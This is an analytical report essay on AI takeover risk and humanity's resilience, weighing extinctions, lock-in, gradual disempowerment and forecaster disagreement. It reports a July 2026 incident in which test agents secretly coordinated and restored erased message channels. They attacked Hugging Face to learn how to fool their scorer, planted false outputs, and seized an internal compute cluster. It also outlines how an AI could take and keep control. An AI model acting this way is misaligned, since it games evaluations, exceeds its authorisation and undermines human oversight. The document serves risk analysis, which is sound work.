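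Neanderthals may have died out because they competed with modern humans for food and territory, or because the climate swung abruptly. There were also so few of them, perhaps tens of thousands at most, that inbreeding and bad luck could have wiped them out even without a rival. Some interbred with modern humans, and people whose ancestry lies outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. If competition was the main cause, being spread across a continent was not enough to protect them. If their population was already too small to last, their extinction is weak evidence about the danger from rivals. In either case, eight billion people are much harder to displace than a few tens of thousands.

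Roughly two thirds of the genera of large mammals, those weighing more than 44 kilograms, died out between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as people spread around the world. Africa lost far fewer genera, possibly because its animals had evolved alongside human hunters and learned to avoid them.

Scientists still argue about how much hunting and how much climate contributed to these extinctions. In North America, hunters spread at about the same time as the climate changed abruptly, so the dates don't separate the two causes. Islands provide a better test. Giant ground sloths survived in the Caribbean for thousands of years after those on the mainland had died out, and disappeared only after people reached the islands. Steller's sea cow survived around two uninhabited islands in the North Pacific, where European sailors found it in 1741. By 1768, hunters had apparently killed the last one.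 But the mammoths of Wrangel Island, off Siberia, died out about 4,000 years ago, apparently before any people arrived.

The sloths and sea cows survived in refuges until hunters reached them. The hunters wanted meat and weren't trying to wipe the animals out, but a small extra loss each year can be enough to drive a slow-breeding species extinct. If hunting makes a population of a million shrink by 1% a year, it will be down to its last animal in about 1,400 years, and no generation of hunters will see much change.

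The first of RAND's four capabilities, an objective of causing extinction, may therefore be necessary for a sudden attack, but not for a slow process in which a more capable competitor takes land, energy and food for its own purposes. People would have a great advantage over sloths because they could notice what was happening and organise against it, but they would have to do so while they still controlled enough resources to stop it.

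A few extinctions don't show that a more capable rival always wins, and how much weight these cases deserve is a matter of judgment. Freitas-Groff used past events to set starting odds for an AI takeover, but warned that the work's theoretical grounding was not ideal and encouraged readers to adjust the results.

### When do AI agents take off?

Some researchers want to use ecological models instead of loose comparisons with animals. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. Moon, a co-author, also worked on RAND's extinction study. Such ecological indicators could be useful for the resilience argument because they might show a danger growing before any disaster occurs.

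*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) similarly models groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In the model, agents gain resources through successful cyberattacks, and the population grows or shrinks depending on whether it adds agents faster than it loses them. If agents can collaborate, their chance of success rises with their number, so the population grows rapidly once it passes a critical size.

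To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose defenders shut down 10% of the agents each day, and each agent's daily chance of gaining enough resources to run one more agent is 0.01% times the number of agents in the group. With 500 agents, that chance is 5%, so the group shrinks. With 1,000, it is 10%, and gains match losses. With 2,000, it is 20%, so the group grows, and does so faster as it gets larger.

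A record of successful defence could be very misleading here. Defenders who had beaten a hundred groups of 500 agents would have a perfect record but no experience of a group that could outgrow them. *Ecology of AI Agents* recommends deploying larger groups gradually while testing how their abilities change with size. It presents its model as a framework for discussion, not a prediction of how real agents will behave.

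In a related dispute, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, defend their earlier warning about AI that can evolve. Boudry agrees that the uncontrolled evolution of such AI would be a serious threat but thinks the original paper overstated how close it is. Müller and colleagues first appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle may be a good reason to act early, but it is not evidence that the danger is close.

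### The Hugging Face break-in

The best evidence so far of AI agents working together against a target comes from July 2026. While testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An assessment quoted by CyberScoop describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents "acting offensively without authorization".

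Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group did things that even a very long-running agent could not have done alone.

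The agents also got around a defence. Earlier in the summer, other agents had exchanged messages through the same internal software store, and OpenAI erased those messages when it rebuilt the store in early July. Agents in the new tests were exchanging messages again within about a day, although the agent that set up the main new channel did not know about the earlier ones. Many agents had the same problem and the same tools, so some found the same solution without a single planner remembering the old channel or waiting for a chance to restore it. OpenAI would have faced much the same difficulty if there had been such a planner.

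The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had impossible tasks, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got those answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online. In both explanations, the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm people or seize power. The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents got their answers.

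Some of the agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then took part anyway, so it would be too reassuring to conclude that they meant no harm. Over 90% of the agents active on the message channel at the height of the attack joined in quickly. Their motives were narrow, but an organisation they attacked still had to deal with hundreds of coordinated intruders. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

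Their findings about motive also rely heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, because there was far too much material for three people to read. The three found no case of the model lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

The agents were far from being an extinction threat by RAND's list. They did not have extinction as an objective, they controlled computers rather than weapons or factories, and they ran entirely on hardware that people maintained. They did show some ability to conceal what they were doing, as at least 7% of the records contained false outputs that agents had planted. The ones that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents meant them to fool the scorer rather than people.

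### How the break-in ended

The attack on Hugging Face ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process unexpectedly shut them down before they had finished. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that this was two days after Hugging Face detected the attack, and that an openly available Chinese AI model helped.

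Meanwhile, agents were still active inside OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July, they worked their way into its internal network and gained full control of a cluster of research computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had not known for about a week that its own agents were responsible. There had been earlier signs. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July did not know how significant this was.

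Once OpenAI understood the problem, it could act quickly, and it began stopping the tests on the day of the alert. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later deactivated and encrypted the main model and barred its researchers from using it. OpenAI has also said that it is isolating its test systems more strictly and using much more computing power to monitor what its models write as they reason.

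This is decent evidence that people can regain control of agents that run on their own computers, and that they learn from the experience. The weak point was slow detection, which an adversary that planned to stay hidden until nobody could stop it would exploit. The agents in this incident were trying to fool a scorer, so it doesn't show how long such an adversary could hide from people.

### People can adapt too

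Defenders of the resilience argument can reply that people also plan and respond. The Mapuche of southern Chile fought the Spanish for generations, adopting horses and changing their tactics. After an uprising in 1598, they drove the Spanish out of the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River and kept most of that territory until Chile conquered it in the 1880s. But the Mapuche had several decades before 1598 to learn how to fight the Spanish, while the Aztecs had about two years. The Spanish also had less to gain from persisting in Chile than in Mexico. People's ability to adapt is therefore a good reply if an AI adversary would be slow or easy to discourage, but not if it would act as quickly as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents were running commands on the company's servers about 30 hours after they found working login credentials exposed on the internet.

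Human defenders would probably have AI too. In a world with many rival AI systems, like the one in Dung's example, systems with conflicting aims might also expose or block one another. The agents in July sometimes interfered with each other, and one complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. But they mostly cooperated, even though they had different tasks and came from two different models.

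Even open conflict between rivals might not help the people caught between them. In 1520, Cortés defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and most of its men then joined him. In Peru, Pizarro's followers fought a civil war against those of his partner, Diego de Almagro, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541, but the Inca still did not regain their empire. Rival AI systems would protect people only if some of them sided with people, or if the balance of power between them let people bargain.

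The strongest reply today is that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. The RAND team judged that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently relies on would almost certainly shut down. An AI that understood this would have a strong reason not to attack. But a patient one, like the attacker Brown and Cox describe, could wait until robots had taken over the work. Companies have commercial reasons to build such robots regardless of what any AI wants, so this protection could weaken without anyone deciding to give it up.

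An AI that depended on people would not need all of them to cooperate. Cortés could not have fed or moved his army without local help, but this dependence did not save the Aztecs, because the Tlaxcalans were willing to help him. An AI in a similar position would need enough people to keep its power stations and chip factories running, and it could pay, persuade or threaten them one group at a time.

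## Can AI cause permanent harm that no recovery follows?

AI could in principle cause permanent harm, and humanity's past recoveries are weak evidence about how likely that is. Every recorded recovery followed a collapse that people could recover from, but a society could also enter a state that nobody can leave, even without collapsing first.

### Normal, collapsed or locked in

Lock-in is a state of the world that, once reached, keeps itself in place indefinitely. Suppose civilisation is always either normal, collapsed or locked in. In any century, a normal civilisation has a 20% chance of collapsing and a 1% chance of passing straight into lock-in. People always repair a collapse before the century ends, but nobody ever gets out of lock-in. The chance of lock-in within ten centuries is then:

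1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

Historians in this world would find about two collapses in a typical thousand years, each followed by a full recovery. That record would help them estimate the chance of going from "collapsed" back to "normal", but however many recoveries it included, it would not measure the chance of going from "normal" to "locked in", which is the dangerous step.

Better recovery wouldn't reduce the danger either. If each recovery took a century, and a collapsed society could not become locked in, the risk over ten centuries would fall slightly, to 8.1%, because civilisation would spend less time in a state where lock-in can happen. Halving the 1% chance of lock-in per century would cut the risk to 4.9%.

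No lock-in of the whole world has happened in about 5,000 years of cities and states, which is some evidence that it is unlikely. Survivorship bias hardly affects this evidence, since people would still be alive to notice most kinds of lock-in. But even if the chance of lock-in had been 1% per century, there would have been about a 60% chance of avoiding it for all fifty centuries. And if lock-in only becomes possible with advanced AI, those centuries aren't evidence about that risk.

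Permanence can also be a matter of degree. *What is lock in* compares definitions of lock-in, including one under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. A regime with a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year would not be strictly permanent, but it would have a 50% chance of lasting almost 700,000 years.

### Extinction and takeover

Extinction is the simplest case because it is plainly permanent. The difficulty is explaining how it would happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the usual account into four steps: AI contributes to a harmful process, the harm spreads widely, attempts to stop it fail, and the survivors fail to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step needs its own evidence, so showing that AI could cause a terrible disaster does not show that it could cause extinction.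 RAND's study of whether an AI could kill everyone was mostly about the later steps.

A takeover could be permanent without killing everyone. It might go like this:

1. Companies and governments give AI systems access to money, networks, factories and weapons because the systems are useful.
2. Some of the systems have goals that conflict with what people want, and more resources would help them reach those goals.
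3. They gain enough control that people can't stop them.
4. They prevent people from taking control back, for example by keeping spare copies of themselves, guarding the power supply and watching for anyone who organises against them.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the second step depends on the system and its constraints, and that a capable AI won't necessarily seek power. Humanity could still recover after the third step, as a country can when it drives out an occupying army. The fourth step makes the loss permanent, and a system with a reason to take control would have the same reason to keep it.

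Recovery would probably become harder the longer the AI stayed in control. People who had run power stations and governments before the takeover would grow old, and their grandchildren would have to learn how to do so from books, if they could get them. After a plague, by contrast, survivors could return to their old trades as soon as the disease had passed.

### A regime that outlives its founders

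People could also use AI to make their own rule permanent. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of values exactly and to build institutions that pursued those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, which is close to what this report means by advanced AI.) Their argument is about whether this is feasible, not how likely anyone is to do it.

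One argument that AI could cause permanent harm starts with the reasons regimes end: leaders die and their successors want something different, officials and soldiers stop obeying, or rivals invade. AI could remove each of these causes.

An AI system could preserve a regime's aims for longer than a succession of human leaders could. Suppose a regime changes leader every 30 years, and each change has a 99% chance of preserving its aims. Those aims have about a 72% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about a 3.5% chance of lasting 10,000. An AI system doesn't age, and a regime could store its exact contents and check them against other copies. Suppose each copy had a 0.1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and the system restored the majority version every year. With three copies, most would be corrupted in the same year about once in 330,000 years. With seven copies, this would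 happen about once in 29 billion years.

Those odds assume that the copies fail independently. A hacker who could reach all seven, or a mistake in the original, would defeat the arrangement. Stored rules also need interpreting as circumstances change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could preserve whole minds as well as rules, and restart those minds to ask them what the founders would have wanted.

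AI systems could also replace the officials and soldiers who might disobey. Rivals are harder to remove, so the argument applies best to an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and defend. According to *What is lock in*, Riedel's definition of lock-in requires a single decision-making body at the highest level, with values that do not change.

Locked-in values could do permanent harm even if they were not cruel. A coalition that sincerely wanted to protect the world from war or tyranny might make its rules impossible to repeal. Later generations would then be unable to correct the founders' moral mistakes. Many people once thought slavery was acceptable, and a lock-in at that time might have preserved it.

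### When institutions stop needing people

The slowest route to permanent harm is for people to lose control of their institutions, which could happen without a hostile AI or a dictator. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this control simply because the institutions no longer needed them.

They argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so an institution that serves people badly enough tends to fail. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

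In the economy, competition would start the process. A company that waits for human approval of every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide. A trained AI can be copied using only computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. As workers and employers come to expect automation, they invest less in human skills, which makes automation even more attractive. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and most people pay for what they want with their wages. If labour's share falls towards zero and nothing replaces it, businesses have less reason to produce things for people.

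In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Someone who judged such a transition by its first decade could reasonably conclude that society had adapted to another new technology.

States would change in a similar way. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens, tend to depend less on those citizens and respond less to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments needed educated workers, and their investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later. Dictators have also needed soldiers and police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated forces would remove that limit on their power.

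The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues note that ideologies that ruined their followers tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems could create and spread ideas without human help, a destructive ideology could survive after ruining its followers.

A healthy institution could rescue a failing one but make other problems worse. If wages collapsed, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this could prevent poverty but worsen the political problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

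Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people direct 95% of an economy and AI systems direct the rest. If the human-directed part grows by 3% a year and the AI-directed part by 20%, then after 30 years the human-directed part would be 2.4 times as large but only 16% of the whole. People would be richer but have little say over what the economy was for. They could become poor later if AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

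Gradual damage from AI could also lead to a sudden catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes smaller disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A society that had forgotten how to work without AI would struggle to recover from that event.

Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and people have no realistic way to reverse it, so handing work to AI is not one in itself. The case for gradual disempowerment is therefore stronger as an account of how people could lose influence than as proof that they could never regain it.

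### Which conditions for recovery would remain?

Most past recoveries had some or all of four conditions in their favour. The table shows how each route would affect them.

| Route | 1. Survivors in many places | 2. Unharmed neighbours | 3. Knowledge and tools | 4. A hazard that ends by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Missing | Missing | Useless without people | Irrelevant once everyone is dead |
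| AI takeover | Probably present | Missing if the takeover is global | Partly present, but AI controls the main tools | Missing |
| Permanent human regime | Present | Missing if the regime is global | Present, but the regime controls their use | Missing |
| Gradual disempowerment | Present | Present only if some countries hold out | Present at first, then fading as skills go unused | Missing while competition continues |

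Under three of the four routes, people would still live in many places, but this would help them much less than it did in a plague, because those routes could put every place under the same system. Waiting would not help either, because something keeps restoring a locked-in regime.

The best hope for recovery is an unharmed neighbour that has kept its independence and could shelter refugees, preserve skills and help other countries regain control. People under a permanent regime might have land and supplies but lack the freedom to rebuild that the survivors in Rodriguez's analysis would have.

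### Why permanence is hard to achieve

Many rulers have promised permanence, and none has achieved it. The first emperor of China's Qin dynasty expected his line to rule for ten thousand generations, but it lasted 15 years. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, which lasted 12 years. These failures are good evidence that permanence is very difficult for human regimes to achieve, but weaker evidence about a regime with AI. Rebels overthrew the Qin and foreign armies defeated the Nazis, and some argue that AI could protect a regime from both.

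The claim that AI could make lock-in possible remains uncertain. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could shape the very long-run future. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail, but nobody has tested the kind of institution it describes. Engineers regularly find faults in systems whose designs looked secure, and a regime meant to last a million years would have to survive faults its designers did not foresee.

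To permanently determine humanity's future, an AI system or government would also need to have no serious rivals, at least at the start. The more AI systems and governments share power, the harder it is for any one of them to do this. But rivalry doesn't protect people from gradual disempowerment, because competition drives it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the best case that people would reverse a slow loss of control. Jedlička argues that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and leave out the strikes, political movements and changes of opinion that would counteract it. One model of runaway AI progress assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

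People might notice that they were losing power and resist, which is a good objection to any forecast that the loss would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues consider this and argue that economic, political and cultural pressures would make resistance difficult even if people tried. The disagreement is mostly about timing. People would have the most leverage early on, while employers still needed them, but that is also when the harm would be hardest to see. If their leverage fell by 5% a year and a movement needed 30 years to win, as some labour movements have, it would finish with about a fifth of the leverage it started with.

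People have begun to notice gradual disempowerment. In October 2026, CBS News covered it for a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. Jedlička also doubts that resistance would be peaceful, and thinks that fear of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before that AI arrives. The conflict might keep people in control, but it could also do serious damage.

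### The dispute of November 2026

People already disagree about whether to hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely give authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive less once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

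The Axios report also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in favour of handing some life-critical decisions to AI. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Castro adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

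Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace people as the driving force behind society. In a lecture, he said people in the industry expect this because they think it is inevitable rather than good. The Harvard Crimson covered the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), and Ball published a version of it as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

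This dispute supports Jedlička's view that people will contest a loss of control. But public statements commit companies to very little, and Amodei observed that all the AI companies are building products to automate increasingly complex work. His distinction between tasks and government would rule out a deliberate transfer of political power, but it would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one task at a time, usually for a good reason.

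Believing that the handover is inevitable could also help cause it. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. People who are sure they will lose control of AI may likewise see no point in making sacrifices to prevent that.

### Can people build in a way back?

People can improve their chances of reversing a loss of control by preparing for it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes two kinds of resilience that this would require. The first keeps it physically possible to regain control. For instance, robots could be built to stop working unless they regularly received authorisation from equipment that people control, and power stations could have manual shutdown switches that no software can override. The second keeps the damage from people's own response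 survivable. Leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown of their country's networks if the country has enough food, medicine and backup power to get through it.

In the three-state example, shutdown switches would lower the 1% chance of going straight from normal to locked in. Stores of food and medicine would mainly help people recover from a collapse, but they would also lower the chance of lock-in if they made leaders willing to act in time.

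Both kinds of preparation suit a sudden takeover better than a slow loss of influence. When AI systems work well and everyone depends on them, shutting them down may never seem worthwhile. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that people would instead need to keep real decision-making rights, the option of replacing AI systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A government could check for these by requiring regular votes to renew any power it had given to an AI system, and by running a hospital or a tax office without AI for a week to find out whether the staff still knew how. Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, so that people can see that they are losing influence while they still have some.

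A permanent human regime is the hardest case to prepare for, because it could use the same safeguards to protect itself. For example, a government with the power to switch off every robot in the country could use it on the robots its opponents rely on. Dividing that power among several governments would make it harder to abuse but would also slow an emergency shutdown.

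## How do forecasters weigh the record against arguments about AI?

Forecasters who expect humanity to survive advanced AI mostly reason from the historical record, in which the world changes slowly and is hard to destroy. Those who fear AI mostly reason from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Two months of structured argument barely changed either side's views. Later evidence shows that the first group underestimated AI's progress, but it doesn't show that they overestimated people's ability to survive it.

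### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, its researchers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who predicted the near future accurately tended to share a particular view of the distant future.

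The institute recruited 169 people. Eighty were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. The other 89 were experts on particular dangers, such as AI or nuclear war, or on existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning.

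In the final forecasts, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A fall in population below 5,000 counted as extinction. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least 10% of people, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

Teams gave the difficulty of killing everyone as one of their main reasons for low forecasts. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people belong to tribes with no outside contact. Others doubted that an AI would search every island and jungle village for people who posed no threat to it, and expected the world's armed forces to fight back.

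Yet the two groups differed less over how likely an AI catastrophe is to end in extinction than their reasons suggest. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives an implied chance of 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. This is only a rough guide, because a group's two medians can come from different people, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

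Doubts about whether advanced AI would arrive explain only part of the superforecasters' confidence that AI won't cause human extinction. The 78 who answered a later survey had earlier given a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Their estimate rose to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption.

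Estimates this small can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a sample of the public, the median estimate of existential risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when researchers presented the question differently.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023, the institute ran a smaller project to find out why people disagreed, with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how divided experts are in general.

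Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. By the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to governments and the public, who had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. This response is evidence of resilience, since acting early could prevent a disaster, but the participants learned of it from the news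 rather than from the sceptics. Another participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arrived.

The study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted only if, for at least a million years, world output stayed below $1 trillion a year (roughly a hundredth of its present level) or the population stayed below one million. This leaves out most forms of disempowerment. If AI systems took permanent control of a rich world with eight billion people, it would not count as an existential catastrophe. One commenter thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk they expected from an AI takeover.

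### How much of the disagreement is about resilience?

The two sides disagree about how resilient the world is, but they disagree even more about whether AI would attack or kill people on a large scale. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary of an interview with Karger by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient to catastrophe.

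Another of the study's questions gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Comparing these with their final estimates of existential catastrophe, we can work out roughly what each side expected to follow such a disaster:

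| | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of people | 32% | 1% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |
| Second figure divided by the first | 63% | 12% |

The two estimates of existential catastrophe differ by a factor of about 170. Disagreement about whether the mass killing would happen accounts for a factor of 32, and disagreement about what would follow accounts for a factor of about five. (This treats every existential catastrophe as starting with mass killing, which the definition did not require.)

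Resilience also affects the first row of the table, because people might prevent the disaster. Several sceptics expected people to foresee the danger and strengthen safeguards. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost, a collective decision or some other reason. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

Some sceptics described a scenario in which AI causes a major collapse, but humanity recovers and then either controls AI or chooses not to develop it again. Cappelen and colleagues do not include this recovery story among their four survival stories.

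### A thousand years instead of a century

Like the concerned group, the sceptics expected AI to become powerful. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But they expected this to change the world much more slowly than the concerned group did. They thought some important tasks would still need people, and that AI would take longer to gain physical abilities than mental ones.

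Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not think being displaced would necessarily be bad.

The gap narrowed when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

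| When AI causes severe harm | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The rows need not add up, because each figure is the median answer to a separate question.)

The sceptics' confidence was mostly about this century. If they had thought that a slow arrival would make AI safe, they would have given a much lower figure for the whole thousand years. For this century, they put the risk of severe harm at 7.6% and the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.12%. One sceptic said that, for their side, "a 1% risk is a high risk". Anyone who cites these sceptics as evidence for the resilience argument should cite both of those estimates for this century.

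### Slow change or a smarter species

Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the prediction that humanity would die out within decades after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the expectation that people would live safely alongside something more intelligent than themselves, because many large mammals had died out after humans arrived.

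Forecasters can estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 from two rival reference classes, though neither fits AI well. The starting estimate is very low if they begin with how slowly the world usually changes, and high if they begin with what happened to species that met a more intelligent one.

The sceptics' final estimate implies that they give very little weight to the class of displaced species. Suppose that class implies a 40% risk by 2100, and the class of slow changes implies none. To reach an overall estimate of 0.12%, someone can give the displaced species a weight of at most 0.3%. They would have to be at least 99.7% confident that slow changes are the right comparison, even though both comparisons are poor. The sceptics' best reply is that the comparison with other species might be apt but apply only centuries from now, when AI has far more power. Their whole case for a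 low risk this century would then depend on AI gaining that power slowly.

The groups also built their estimates differently. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has four independent items with a 50% chance each, the first method gives about a 6% chance of extinction and the second about 94%. Each method ignores other routes to the outcome it makes look unlikely, so a long list of conditions is weak evidence until someone has looked for those routes.

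Sceptics also gave less weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. They wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, which is a safe standard only if minor incidents come before a catastrophe.

### Who was right about AI's progress?

The experts have done better so far on AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four were about how quickly AI would improve on particular tests, and both groups underestimated the progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

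| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On average, the experts assigned the outcomes about two and a half times as much probability. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would greatly overstate the evidence, because the same general progress in AI drove all four results.

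The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts performed equally well overall across the 38 questions. Both groups had expected clean-energy technology to improve faster than it did. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Assuming that the world changes slowly would have made forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI, so the results don't show that the assumption is bad in general.

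The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of long-term risks, so short-run accuracy gives little guidance about whose view of existential risk to trust. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

### What forecasters think now

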